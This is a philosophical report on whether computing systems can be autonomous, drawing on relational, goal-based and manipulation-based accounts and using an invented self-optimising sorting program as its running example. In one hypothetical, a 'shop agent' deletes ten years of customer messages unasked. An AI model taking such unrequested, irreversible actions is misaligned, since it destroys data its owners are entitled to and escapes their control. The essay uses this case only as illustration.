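# Whether a computing system can be autonomous or independent

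## The question and its terms

In computing, people call a system autonomous when it does its work without someone directing each step. The term covers robots, self-driving cars, software that manages other software, and agents, which are programs that act on somebody's behalf. It comes from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), so autonomy literally means self-government. People often use "independent" in place of "autonomous", but it has a different meaning. A system is independent of something if it does not need that thing, or if that thing does not determine what it does, so a description of a system as independent is incomplete unless we know what it is independent of.

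Grammatically, "autonomous" resembles "heavy" and "square", which describe properties an object has by itself, but people use it differently. Suppose a car drives its passenger home. One observer calls it autonomous because nobody touched the wheel. Another disagrees because the passenger chose the destination. A third points out that the manufacturer decided what counts as safe driving, and that the car gets its maps from a distant server. They agree about what the car did, but they compare it with different ideas of a fully independent car. An imagined situation of complete independence against which a speaker measures a real system is called an ideal context, and speakers seldom state theirs. If every use of the word depends on an ideal context, and no system could match the ideal, "autonomous" may describe only the car's distance from something that does not exist, and nothing in the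 car itself. This suspicion could be wrong, since "tall" also works by comparison and nobody needs an idea of the tallest possible person to use it.

### Three questions

The puzzle runs together three questions that can have different answers:

1. Do "autonomous" and "independent" have a definite meaning when people apply them to computing systems?
2. Is complete independence possible for such a system?
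3. Does anything short of complete independence deserve the name?

Even if no computing system can be fully autonomous, the word might still apply to systems that come close. "Vacuum" is used this way. Physicists can say exactly what a perfect vacuum would be, and no pump produces one, but engineers still call the inside of a chamber a vacuum once the pressure is low enough for the job. Perpetual motion is also well defined and impossible, but nobody uses the term for a flywheel that spins for a week. A separate argument is needed to show whether "autonomous" is more like "vacuum" or "perpetual motion".

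In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe call autonomy "one of the most used but least operationalised words" in research on software agents. They observe that their colleagues tend to apply the label to any agent that behaves flexibly without human direction, so nobody can identify a part of the agent as the source of its autonomy. The definition in the European Union's AI Act, quoted in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, is also imprecise. It covers machine-based systems that operate "with varying levels of autonomy", which makes autonomy a matter of degree, but it gives no scale and does not say from whom the system is autonomous.

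Part of the trouble is that "autonomy" is ambiguous. *Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) explains that engineers use the word to mean the capacity to work without human guidance towards a goal that somebody has fixed. Philosophers since Kant have used it to mean the capacity to give oneself the law, which includes deciding what one's goal will be. A self-driving car can be autonomous in the engineers' sense without being autonomous in the philosophers' sense. This ambiguity is weak evidence that the word is empty, since each sense has a meaning and writers can say which one they intend.

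A harder problem to fix is that the standard for autonomy keeps rising. Thórisson and Helgasson, in a review of designs for artificial minds, had defined autonomous systems as ones that perform tasks automatically in a changing environment and learn to serve their high-level goals better. The roboticist Antonio Chella replied, in Duch, Tan and Franklin's collection *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (2012), that designers typically build in their own rules of thumb and call them "cognitive" modules. He argued that real autonomy requires a body and a long, close engagement with the world. But he also conceded that even the most classic AI program runs inside a physical device, and that insects, which do very well on embodiment, are poor candidates for autonomy. His requirement therefore includes things he wants to exclude, so he has to add further conditions.

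The computer scientist Ian Witten, in *In Search of "Autonomy"*, looked at AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s and found that they did not escape an old criticism, that the programmer had planted their goals. He then compared them with animals. Cells in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, respond to the salt level of the blood, and their sensitivity determines how much water the body holds. On this account, biology has planted that goal about as literally as any programmer could. If planted goals disqualify a machine from being autonomous, they seem to disqualify a dog too, and then the standard no longer distinguishes one thing from another. A defender of the strict standard can answer that dogs, or at least people, also have higher goals that nobody planted. Witten himself thought those much harder to trace.

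### Program, data, interpreter and input

Arguments about whether software can be independent depend on a few facts about how software works. A program is a list of instructions written in a language with strict rules. It expresses an algorithm, which is a set of steps for getting a particular output from a given input. A part of a program that does one job is called a routine. For example, one routine for sorting a list of names compares the first two names and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. It then moves along one place and does the same, and so on to the end of the list. It starts again from the top each time it reaches the end, and stops after a pass with no swaps.

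The names are the data that the instructions operate on. Written instructions do nothing until something carries them out. A person could follow them with a stack of index cards. In a computer, an interpreter reads each instruction and carries it out. Programmers often use "interpreter" only for a program that does this, but such a program needs something to carry out its own instructions. Ultimately, the processor's circuits execute the simplest instructions directly.

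"Program" and "data" are roles, and the same text can play both. A sorting routine is a program when it sorts names, but it is data when a programmer corrects it in a text editor, which is then the program. Software can change itself in the same way, by opening a file that contains part of its own text, changing some lines, and running the result.

Input is anything that enters a system from outside after it starts. A list of names that a clerk types into a running program is input, but a list the programmer already wrote into the code is not. Random numbers are input if they come from a device that measures electrical noise, but not if the program calculates them by formula from a starting value it already contains, however disorderly they look.

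### A program that rewrites its own sorting routine

This report uses one invented example for most of the arguments. A programmer writes software for a mail-order shop, including a routine that sorts the customer list. She adds a second part that makes two hundred copies of the sorting routine every night and alters each one slightly. One copy might run every second pass backwards, and another might stop short of the end of the list, where earlier passes have already put the names in order. The program then runs all the copies on a test that the programmer wrote, discards any that sort a list wrongly, and times the rest. If one of them is faster than the current routine, it replaces that routine the next day.

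Nobody needs to be in the building. After a year the routine may not share a line with the one its author wrote, and she may be unable to explain why it is fast. All the same, the nightly run changes only the routine. It leaves alone:

- the test, meaning the practice lists, the check for correct order, and the rule that less time is better;
- the search method, meaning how the program alters the copies, how many it makes, and when a copy replaces the current routine;
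- the language, which settles what counts as an instruction;
- the machine, with its processor, memory and clock.

The test is short, but it has a large influence on which routine the program ends up with. If the practice lists are nearly in order, the program will end up with a routine that is quick on nearly ordered lists, even if the shop's real lists look different. Any of the four could be changed in principle. For example, the programmer could have let the nightly run alter the search method as well, though in this program she did not.

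### Designer, operator and environment

A system may be independent of its designer, its operator or its environment without being independent of the others. The designer is whoever wrote or trained the system before it ran. The operator is whoever directs the system, or can stop it, while it runs. The environment is everything outside the boundary that someone draws around the system, including its power supply and its sources of data. In the shop, the programmer is the designer, and the manager who can cancel the nightly run is the operator. On a given night the program runs without either of them, but it still contains a test that the programmer wrote and nothing from the manager. Working unattended is therefore poor evidence that a system is independent of its designer.

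The roboticist Luc Steels emphasized this difference. Luck and d'Inverno, in a shorter paper also called *Autonomy*, report his view that an autonomous system has to form and adapt its behaviour while it operates. On this view, most robots and traditional AI systems are merely automatic, because they remain under the control of their designers. The sorting program is hard to classify this way, because it adapts its behaviour while operating, but its designer's test governs every adaptation.

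"Wrote or trained" covers machine learning, in which a program works out its own settings from examples. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* says that people define the learning algorithm, determine the training data and specify the task, and that the rules come out of those. It therefore calls it a common misconception that such a system makes its own rules and so has no designer in the relevant sense. The paper is right about where the rules come from, and the same is true of the sorting program, whose author supplied everything except the winning routine. The paper also claims that people therefore keep "complete supervision" of the process, but this does not follow, because people can choose the procedure and the examples without knowing what the rules will be.

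What counts as the environment depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, which speakers often don't specify. If the system is only the shop's program, the computer is part of the environment. Every clock reading is then input, affected by the processor's temperature and whatever else was running that night. If the system is the whole computer, the clock is inside it and its readings are no longer input, though the electricity still comes from the wall. So the sentence "the program improves itself without input" can be false under the first boundary and true under the second, even though nothing in the shop has changed.

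The wall socket also helps separate two senses in which a program can depend on something outside it. The program may need that thing, or that thing may determine what the program does. The program needs electricity, but the electricity does not determine which routine wins. It does not need this particular test, since it could run on another, but the test does much to determine the winner.

### Where "self-optimising" comes from

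The sorting program is a small example of self-optimising software, which changes its own settings or code to score better on some measure. A campaign that IBM began in 2001 did much to spread the term in computing. Paul Horn, the company's head of research, introduced the idea of "autonomic computing" in a talk at Harvard that March, and IBM published a manifesto, *Autonomic Computing*, in October. IBM was worried about complexity. Some operating environments had passed 30 million lines of code, written by more than 4,000 programmers, and the company expected a worldwide shortage of people able to manage such systems. Horn took the word "autonomic" from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious attention.

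Two of Horn's colleagues, Kephart and Chess, turned the manifesto into a research programme. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003) divided self-management into self-configuration, self-optimisation, self-healing and self-protection. They argued for self-optimisation because a large database might have hundreds of settings that few people knew how to tune, and tuning one subsystem could disrupt the others. An autonomic system would monitor itself, experiment with its settings and keep learning. In their design, software called an autonomic manager watches a resource, such as a storage device or a database, analyses what it observes, plans a change and carries it out. It repeats this cycle for as long as the system runs.

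Neither document described this as freedom from human purposes. The tuning serves "predetermined system goals", in IBM's words, and the manifesto describes an autonomic system as "independent in its ability to manage itself" but also says that it cannot exist in a sealed environment. Kephart and Chess predicted that components would refuse requests for service that did not fit their goals, but those goals come from the designer, from other components with authority, or from agreements with peers.

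In *Autonomic Computing* (2007), Fink and Frincke wrote that "autonomic" had traditionally meant that normal operation continues without intervention, whereas "autonomous" implies a sense of self, needs, and freedom to act. They thought the vision had outgrown its name, because software that seeks out its own upgrades and negotiates its own contracts is better described as autonomous. Their own example counts against this, though, because the system in it has a good deal of freedom to act but no say over the policy it follows. It buys internet capacity for an online shop, and its policy is to spend as little as possible while covering the peak demand predicted from the past week's traffic. It commits the company's money without supervision, but it will be unprepared for the holiday rush because whoever wrote the policy forgot about holidays.

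### Four positions

Four accounts of autonomy compete to describe cases like these.

- A system is autonomous only from a particular party and about a particular matter, which makes autonomy a relation, as Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, argued.
- A system is autonomous if it generates its own goals, and in the strict sense that Luck and d'Inverno set out, it either does so or does not.
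- No machine can be independent, because whatever changes the way it works must come from outside it, a view that the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby defended.
- A system is autonomous if its processes produce and maintain one another, a property called organisational closure, even though energy and matter come from outside.

Some of these accounts are compatible. Someone might agree with Ashby that complete independence is impossible and still say, with Castelfranchi, that the sorting program is autonomous from the shop manager in its choice of routine. Castelfranchi's account is harder to reconcile with Luck and d'Inverno's strict one. The sorting program has limited, specifiable autonomy under Castelfranchi's account but none under Luck and d'Inverno's, because its author supplied the goal of speed.

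## Autonomy as independence from someone about something

The three observers of the self-driving car disagree only because each of them leaves part of the claim unsaid. The car is autonomous from its passenger about steering but not about the destination, and it is not autonomous from its manufacturer about what counts as safe driving. All of these statements are true, and anyone who knows how the car works can check them. On the relational view, "the car is autonomous" is incomplete in the same way as "the car is faster", and nobody can say whether it is true until the speaker adds from whom the car is autonomous and about what.

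Castelfranchi proposed in 1995 that autonomy is independence from someone about something. His later work with Rino Falcone treats it as a relation between three things, which Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, writes as (X, Y, B): agent X is autonomous from agent Y about goal B. Castelfranchi's lecture slides *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011) add that whether X is autonomous can also depend on the context. For example, a self-driving car may need no help from its passenger on a clear motorway but rely heavily on the passenger in snow.

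Sanchis gives a good reason to specify whom an agent is autonomous from and about what. A common definition says that an autonomous agent acts without direct intervention from others and controls its own actions and internal state. People don't meet this definition, because nobody controls all of their actions, let alone their internal state, yet hardly anyone doubts that people have some autonomy. Sanchis attributes the problem to treating the agent as a whole, when it may be autonomous in one respect and not in another.

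Political philosophers had a similar argument about freedom. Many of them distinguished between negative freedom (freedom from something) and positive freedom (freedom to do something). MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, replied that every claim about an agent's freedom contains both and has the form "x is free from y to do or become z", where x is the agent, y is a possible obstacle, and z is an action or a condition. If a speaker leaves one of these out, the listener has to infer it from the context. For example, "free beer" is beer that people may drink without the usual obligation to pay.

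A listener needs to know what y covers even when a sentence seems to need only two places. In one of MacCallum's examples, Smith is free to leave the country because no law forbids it. But Smith may have promised somebody that he would stay, or he may not have the money for a ticket, and whether the sentence is misleading depends on which of these obstacles count. MacCallum concluded that writers who seem to have rival concepts of freedom usually share one concept but differ over who the agent is, what counts as an obstacle, and what the agent might want to do. Skinner, in *A Third Concept of Liberty*, describes the belief in a single formula as one of the most widely accepted claims in the theory of liberty, and largely credits MacCallum's article for it.

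The comparison with computing is imperfect. MacCallum limited his claim to agents. "The sky is free of clouds" means only that there are no clouds, and a critic could say that "the program is free of human control" is the same kind of remark. Another difference is that MacCallum's y is an obstacle, whereas Castelfranchi's Y is usually somebody whose help X might need. Smith's lack of money for a ticket is an example of both, since it keeps him at home and makes him dependent on anyone who could lend him the money.

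### What it takes to depend on something

Castelfranchi treats autonomy as the absence of dependence. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) describes an agent as autonomous from, or dependent on, other agents or its environment with respect to a particular resource it needs and a particular goal. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a blog post on Castelfranchi's earlier work with Rosaria Conte, distinguishes dependence on a resource from dependence on another agent's action. The sorting program depends on electricity as a resource. If it had to send its two hundred copies to another firm for timing, it would also depend on that firm's action. According to the post, no autonomous agent is self-sufficient.

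*Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022) defines dependence in terms of power over a task. An agent has this power if it has the ability and resources to reach the goal by some action, in a given context and at a given time. Ability is the probability of success, and it must be above some high threshold for the agent to have power over the task. Agent i depends on agent j for a task if i lacks power over it and j has that power. This dependence is "objective" because it holds whether or not either agent knows about it.

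The paper also counts i as dependent on j if i's own means are merely less convenient than j's. That definition seems too broad, because a shop with a working generator does not need the electricity company just because the company's power is cheaper.

The paper's distinction between needing any one of several agents and needing all of them is more useful. Suppose that two companies could each supply the shop with power. The shop doesn't need either particular company, since it could use the other, but it does need one of them. A system can therefore depend on a group of suppliers without depending on any particular one.

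Castelfranchi also distinguishes executive autonomy, the ability to pursue a given goal without Y, from motivational autonomy, which means having goals of one's own. He calls motivational autonomy the complete form. A system that has it can still serve somebody else. For example, a shop assistant who sorts the customer list because the manager asked has adopted the manager's goal, perhaps to keep her job, but she could have refused. The sorting program cannot refuse the goal of speed, which its programmer wrote into it, so it has executive autonomy at most.

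### Nine answers about one program

Dependence theory doesn't fully account for past influence, as in the programmer's test. To cover both senses of independence, we need to ask two questions about each Y and B. If Y disappeared now, could the program still manage B? And if Y had chosen or behaved differently, would B have been different?

The table below applies these questions to the program, with the system's boundary drawn around the whole computer.

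| Autonomous from | about the choice of routine? | about the choice of test? | about the supply of power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the operator (the shop manager) | Yes, on any night when the manager doesn't cancel the run | No. The manager cannot rewrite the test, but neither can the program | No. The manager can switch the computer off |
| the designer (the programmer) | In part. She doesn't pick the winner, but her test and search method limit what can win | No. She wrote it | Yes for the supply, though her decision to make two hundred copies affects how much the run uses |
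| the environment | Nearly. A hot room might slow the processor and tip a close race | No. Nothing outside alters the test, even when the shop's real lists change, but the program doesn't choose it | No. The electricity comes from the wall |

Each of these answers is slightly different. Someone thinking of the manager and the routine will call the program autonomous, while someone thinking of the programmer and the test will deny it, even though they don't disagree about the program itself.

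The middle column also shows a problem with defining autonomy as the absence of dependence. The program does not depend on the manager for its test, because the manager can't supply one. Castelfranchi and Falcone's two-way division would therefore make the program autonomous from the manager about the test, which is absurd, since the program has no control over the test. The relational view needs the further condition that X must itself be able to settle B. The 2022 definition of power can express this condition.

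Without some such condition, a thing needs very little to count as autonomous. In *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy*, an essay that was not peer reviewed, Lodwich (2016) considers a rock that keeps its shape against most outside influences. He finds it odd at first, but then quite convincing, to call the rock autonomous. Castelfranchi can refuse to call it that, because a rock has no goal for B to stand for. But he then has to explain what it is for a machine to have a goal, and the three places don't explain this.

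### Sorting the definitions

Sanchis classifies definitions of autonomy by three criteria. A definition is global if it applies to the whole agent and partial if it applies to one part or one matter. It is social if it mentions another agent and nonsocial otherwise. It is absolute if an agent either has autonomy or lacks it, and relative if autonomy has levels.

Sanchis classes Luck and d'Inverno's account as global, nonsocial and absolute because it depends only on whether an agent can generate a goal. A model by Barber and colleagues is partial, social and relative. It rates an agent separately for each goal, on levels that run from carrying out another agent's orders to making plans for other agents as well. Castelfranchi and Falcone's definition, in which X is autonomous from Y about Z, is social, as Sanchis says, and also partial, because it concerns one goal at a time. But when Y is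 the environment, the same theory becomes nonsocial by his test, since the environment isn't an agent. The distinction between social and nonsocial therefore seems to classify the wording of definitions more than the ideas behind them.

Sanchis calls an agent autonomous with regard to an attribute, such as its ability to move, if it can choose unpredictably among several ways of using that attribute and can change its choice while running. He built a program that travelled between Linux computers, collected the names of the people logged in, and emailed them to its user. At each step, a predictable procedure selected a way of travelling. Depending on a random draw, the program then kept that selection, jumped to a random machine instead, or ended.

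Sanchis classes this definition as nonsocial because it mentions no second agent. Yet he says the random draw protects the program from explicit or implicit commands, and a command has to come from somebody. The definition makes more sense with Y, the second agent, filled in. The program is autonomous from its user about which machine it visits next, but not from Sanchis about the list of options or their probabilities, because he set them. The random draw keeps the user from steering the program, but the program doesn't control the draw either.

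Naming Y and B does not settle every dispute, because people can also disagree about what has to go on inside X. Sanchis reports that two well-known definitions of an autonomous agent, one by Jennings and Wooldridge and one by Franklin and Graesser, both include the thermostat. Sifakis (2018) excludes it in *Autonomous Systems*. All of them could agree that a thermostat switches the heating on without a person's help, but Sifakis objects that it follows a fixed procedure towards fixed goals and has nothing to interpret. For him, an autonomous agent has to perform at least one of five functions: interpreting sensor data, building a model of its surroundings, choosing among goals, planning, and adjusting its own behaviour.

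### Laws, standards and scales

The EU AI Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" specifies only X, the machine-based system, and leaves Y and B open. By Sanchis's criteria, the phrase is global, nonsocial and relative. This combination is awkward because a system may have high autonomy about one matter and low autonomy about another, and then it has no single level. Lodwich makes this point about robots, which can be very flexible at planning and helpless at basic movements, or the reverse. He also reports that the US Department of Defense warned against putting effort into models of autonomy levels because such models did not improve the performance of its forces.

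The levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) defined for cars are much more specific. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises them. At level 0 a human does all the driving. At level 2 the car combines several automated functions but the driver has to stay engaged, and at level 3 the driver must be ready to take over. A level 4 car performs every driving function under specific conditions, and a level 5 car does so under all conditions. In these levels, Y is the human driver, B is driving, and the conditions are the context. A car's level doesn't show whether it is independent from its manufacturer, or from the passenger who picks the destination.

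In this summary the levels measure "driving automation". Sifakis reproduces a version from Wikipedia under the heading of autonomy levels. The change is harmless as long as readers remember that the scale concerns drivers and driving, but that is easier to forget with "full autonomy" than with "full driving automation".

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the car scale to AI agents in general. Their scale measures independence from the principal, which is usually the person or group directing the system but can be another AI system. At the lowest of the six levels, the system can act only as the principal dictates. In the middle, it does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions, and at the top it performs all tasks without oversight or control. A separate scale covers goals, and its highest level includes generating one's own goals without limit. Because the two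 scales measure executive and motivational autonomy separately, a system could be at the top of one and near the bottom of the other.

However, the adaptation made B vaguer by replacing "driving" with "tasks". The sorting program is much simpler than the systems the scale was meant for, but its level on the scale depends on what counts as a task. If the tasks are all the work of the shop, the program does one of them and belongs at the second-lowest level. If they are the steps in choosing a routine, it does them all unsupervised and belongs at or near the top.

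Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, are more exact about B. Their five levels describe how much control a machine-learned model has over the program around it, and for each level they say who controls what:

- At the lowest level the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and a human is in control.
- One level up, the model picks between branches of the program. A human decides how each function works, and the system decides when it runs.
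- At the middle level the model chooses a tool and the details of its use, so a human decides what gets done and the system decides how.
- Next comes the multi-step agent. A human decides which functions exist, and the system decides which to use, when and how.
- At the top the model writes and runs new code, and only the system is in control.

Their difficulty is with Y, because the levels are supposed to reflect both less input from the user and less code from the developer, and these need not decrease together. The sorting program gets no input from a user at night, but its developer wrote everything except the winning routine. It also creates and runs new code, which would put it at the top level if the scale covered programs without a machine-learned model. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". The program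 is not fully autonomous by that definition, because it changes only what its programmer allowed it to change.

Even their top level leaves something to a human. The sample line of code that illustrates it creates a program in response to a user's request. The system may control how it writes and runs the code, but the user still decides what the code is for. In relational terms, "fully autonomous" therefore means at most that the system is independent from the user about how to carry out the request.

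### Whether this is only delegation

A sceptic can accept all of this and still conclude that the word "autonomy" is unnecessary. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, points out that when engineers first called systems autonomous, they meant only that the systems had more flexibility in how they achieved their goals. People outside the system still determine its goals and rules. He would therefore replace "autonomous driving" with "automated driving". On this view, "the program is autonomous from the manager about the choice of routine" means only that somebody left that choice to the program, much as a shopkeeper who starts a dishwasher delegates the washing-up without thinking that the machine governs itself.

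Falcone and Castelfranchi, who defend the relational view, have encouraged this reading. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* proposes using their theory of delegation to specify different levels of autonomy.

But a system can be autonomous without anyone delegating a job to it. The environment never delegates anything, yet a computer with a charged battery can keep working through a power cut, which makes it autonomous from the mains for an hour or so. Similarly, a delivery robot can take a shortcut through a gate its owner forgot to lock, without her help, though she never left that decision to the robot. People can also delegate a job to a system that can't do it. If the manager gives the program a list too long for the computer's memory, the program depends on someone with a larger machine, whatever the manager believes.

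Knowing what has been delegated to X also tells us little about X itself, which Castelfranchi's theory does describe. In his 1995 paper, he examines which features of an agent's design protect it from influence. He argues that an autonomous agent has a "double filter", controlling both what it believes and which goals it adopts. Promises and threats may persuade such an agent to act, but they can't make it believe something. The sorting program lacks this protection however much the manager delegates to it, because anyone able to edit its test can give it a different goal.

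Rehak's objection is strongest where Y is the designer and B is a choice of means. The sorting program can choose its own routine because the programmer left that choice open, and "she delegated it" describes this at least as well as "it is autonomous from her". His worry that the public will read more into the word than engineers mean is also reasonable. But these are objections to what the word suggests, and they don't show that the claim is empty. "She left the routine to the program and kept the test for herself" is a definite claim that anyone can check by reading the code. Castelfranchi concedes part of Rehak's point, since he regards motivational autonomy as the complete form, and a program that chooses only its means doesn't have it.

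## Autonomy as having goals of one's own

Castelfranchi allows for forms of autonomy that fall short of motivational autonomy, but Luck and d'Inverno hold that, in their strict sense of the word, motivational autonomy is the only form. In their view, an autonomous agent generates its own goals, chooses which to pursue, and adopts others' goals only when that furthers its own ends. They treat autonomy as having no degrees, because an agent either can do this or can't.

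Independence does have degrees, but Luck and d'Inverno think much practical work on agents is wrong to equate it with autonomy, because an autonomous agent can depend on others. The shop assistant may need a colleague's help to reach the top shelf, but she still has goals of her own. Luck and d'Inverno nevertheless accept independence as a practical stand-in for autonomy, since engineers can measure and compare it.

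Independence isn't a very good stand-in for strict autonomy. The sorting program runs for a year without help, while the assistant asks for help every day, so the program is more independent of the shop's staff, although she is autonomous in the strict sense and the program is not. Even a rough approximation should tend to rise and fall with the thing it approximates, and nothing guarantees that independence does so with autonomy. Luck and d'Inverno might not mind, since they warn against dogmatism in practical work and say that the label matters little if a system is robust and flexible enough for its job.

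Generating goals may also be a matter of degree. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) calls autonomy relative, because genes and surroundings influence even people's goals. It uses Zeigler's 1990 three-level scale. A system at level 1 achieves the objectives it is given, one at level 2 also adapts to changes in its environment, and one at level 3 develops its own objectives. Even at level 3, an agent might generate one goal and adopt a hundred others. Luck and d'Inverno can keep their distinction all or nothing by saying that generating one goal is enough, but then an agent that invents a single trivial goal is as autonomous as a person who plans her own life.

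### Where the chain of goals stops

Luck and d'Inverno count anything that serves a goal as an agent, even if the goal came from someone else. The sorting program looks for a faster routine because the programmer gave it that goal. She adopted the goal from the manager, who wanted the customer list ready before opening time. If everyone had adopted the goal from someone else, the chain would go back forever and nobody would have started it.

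Luck and d'Inverno stop this regress with what they call motivations. A motivation is a desire or preference that affects an agent's reasoning or behaviour and doesn't derive from anything higher. Greed, their example, can give someone a reason to form the goal of robbing a bank, but it isn't itself a goal because it doesn't describe a state of affairs to bring about. The chain of adopted goals ends at an agent that generates a goal from a motivation. In the shop, it might end with the manager's wish to make money.

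This account doesn't require the last agent in the chain to be a person. Suppose the programmer replaces the sorting program with a more capable one, the shop agent. It keeps a number called "thrift", which rises whenever the computer wastes time or storage. When thrift passes a certain level, the agent finds the largest source of waste and sets itself the goal of removing it. One night it speeds up the sorting, and the next night, without being asked, it deletes ten years of old customer messages. Thrift doesn't describe any particular state of affairs, and nothing else in the agent's reasoning explains it. By Luck and d'Inverno's definition, the shop agent seems to be autonomous.

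The obvious objection is that the agent's thrift adds a step to the explanation, but the explanation still leads back to people. The agent deleted the messages because it was thrifty, and the programmer made it thrifty because she had heard the manager complain about the cost of storage.

Luck and d'Inverno say that, by definition, nobody can control an autonomous agent's autonomy from outside. But they grant that a designer can give the agent motivations that constrain it from within, which puts the control "on-board". This makes designing such an agent look much like ordinary programming. A programmer who wants the messages gone can write in that goal or a motivation that will produce it, and it isn't obvious that the agent has more say in the second case.

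Whether the objection succeeds depends on what it means for a motivation not to derive from anything higher. The agent's thrift does not derive from any further reason the agent has, but it does derive from whoever put it there. Philosophers similarly disagree about whether human freedom depends only on how an agent is organised now (structural accounts) or also on how it came to be that way (historical accounts).

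### Judging an agent by its present organisation

The best-known structural account is Harry Frankfurt's, which relies on the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that this craving didn't move her. If she smokes anyway, the act is less fully her own than it would be if she were happy to have the desire. Adewumi and colleagues describe this kind of view as "procedural autonomy", which means acting on the desire one wants to have, whatever its content. Some critics find this insufficient because a person could endorse terrible values and still count as autonomous.

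The shop agent acts on thrift but has no attitude towards it. The programmer could add a second layer that reviews the agent's goals and reduces the influence of thrift when customers complain. If the review leaves thrift unchanged, the agent is acting on a motivation that another part of it has approved. One can doubt that comparing numbers amounts to wanting anything, but that doubt concerns what is inside the agent. On a structural account, it makes no difference that the programmer wrote both layers.

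Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, specifies the structure a machine needs to set its own goals and values. The machine must have a "self modification function", which can restructure the part of the system that evaluates its perceptions and memories and selects its actions. Under this specification, it doesn't matter who supplied the function.

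Yamada also argues that whether a system counts as autonomous depends on the behaviour other people see. These two ideas are hard to reconcile, because a designer could write a timetable of new goals in advance. A program following that timetable might behave exactly like one that had revised its goals itself, and differ only in its internal workings.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza instead require the ability to recognise reasons and act on them. As compatibilists, they think people can be morally responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. One way to test for this ability is to ask what an agent would have done if it had a strong reason to act differently. For example, the programmer could tell a copy of the shop agent that tax inspectors need the old messages, and see whether it keeps them. The agent would fail because it considers only waste, but a better one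 might pass. By itself, this test is structural, since nobody needs to know where the ability came from.

Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, uses Fischer and Ravizza's theory to argue that machines cannot have the autonomy of persons. She connects autonomy to responsibility, which she thinks depends on people making demands of one another and answering them. She argues that machines cannot recognise others as moral equals or respond to blame with a justification or remorse. This is true of the shop agent, but a two-year-old can't justify herself to others either, and she plainly has wants of her own. Battaglia's argument is therefore a better reason to think that machines aren't responsible than that they can't have their own goals.

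Structural accounts answer the installation objection by making a motivation's origin irrelevant, but this creates a problem when somebody tampers with an agent. Suppose a rival breaks into the shop's computer overnight and changes both layers, so that the agent now wants to send customers to the rival's shop and approves of wanting this. The agent is as well organised as it was before, so a structural account implies that it is equally self-governing, even though the rival has just taken it over.

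### Professor Plum and Ernie

Derk Pereboom's four-case argument, published in 2001, raises the same problem about people. In each case, Professor Plum kills White for personal gain. In a later version of the first case, a neuroscientist presses a button just before Plum begins to deliberate, making his reasoning more selfish. Plum still thinks the matter over, but Pereboom judges that he is not responsible. The four cases involve different degrees of manipulation, but Plum meets the conditions of the main compatibilist theories in all of them, according to an essay from the IEET, an emerging-technology think tank. Pereboom wants to conclude that ordinary people, whom nobody manipulates, are not responsible either.

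The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* sets out the general form of such arguments:

1. If someone manipulates an agent into an act in this way, the agent is not free or responsible, despite meeting the compatibilists' conditions.
2. An agent whose act earlier causes determine is not relevantly different from the manipulated agent.
3. Therefore an agent whose act earlier causes determine is not free or responsible either.

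We can build a similar series for the shop agent. In each version, thrift is at 80 when the agent decides to delete the messages.

- An engineer watches the agent and sets thrift to 80 just before it chooses, because she wants the messages gone.
- She sets thrift to 80 before the agent first starts, and then leaves it alone.
- Nobody picks the number, and the agent arrives at it by training on the shop's records.
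- The number is the result of a copying error.

The agent is organised the same way at the moment of choice in every case, so a structural account gives the same verdict in every case. The agent never chooses the number, which counts against saying that the engineer governs it at the top of the list and that it becomes more autonomous further down. If autonomy requires choosing one's own motivations, the agent lacks it throughout, and so do people, since nobody chooses the temperament they are born with. If an agent is less autonomous because someone intended the result, then an agent with a copying error is more autonomous than a carefully designed one, which can't be right because an accident isn't self-government.

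A more plausible view is that only the engineer who keeps intervening takes the agent's autonomy away. Buckareff argues for something like this in Plum's case in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. He thinks direct manipulation replaces the causal process with one that isn't an exercise of Plum's agency at all. This would explain why Plum isn't responsible without implying anything about people nobody manipulates. It also wouldn't threaten the autonomy of an agent whose designer finished her work before the agent started.

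Alfred Mele's zygote case is designed to remove the continuing intervention:

1. A goddess, Diana, lives in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years.
2. From her knowledge of the state of the universe and its laws, she works out that a zygote with a particular constitution, placed in a woman named Mary, will grow into someone who brings the event about.
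3. She creates that zygote.
4. Thirty years later the resulting man, Ernie, who has ideal self-control, deliberates rationally, decides that a certain act is best, and performs it. The event occurs.

Mele's argument is that Ernie is neither free nor responsible, and that his zygote doesn't differ significantly from any other zygote in a deterministic universe. It follows that nobody in such a universe is free or responsible. Mele sees no way to deny the similarity between the zygotes, so he advises compatibilists to dispute the claim about Ernie.

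Ernie resembles a programmed agent more than Plum does, because Diana, like a programmer, does most of her work before the agent starts. However, Diana knew exactly what Ernie would do, whereas the shop agent's programmer was surprised to find the messages gone. If this difference matters, the agent's autonomy depends on her not foreseeing what it would do, and the agent would not be autonomous if a programmer who foresaw everything had written the same code. It is hard to believe that two identical programs with identical inputs could differ in autonomy because of what their programmers foresaw.

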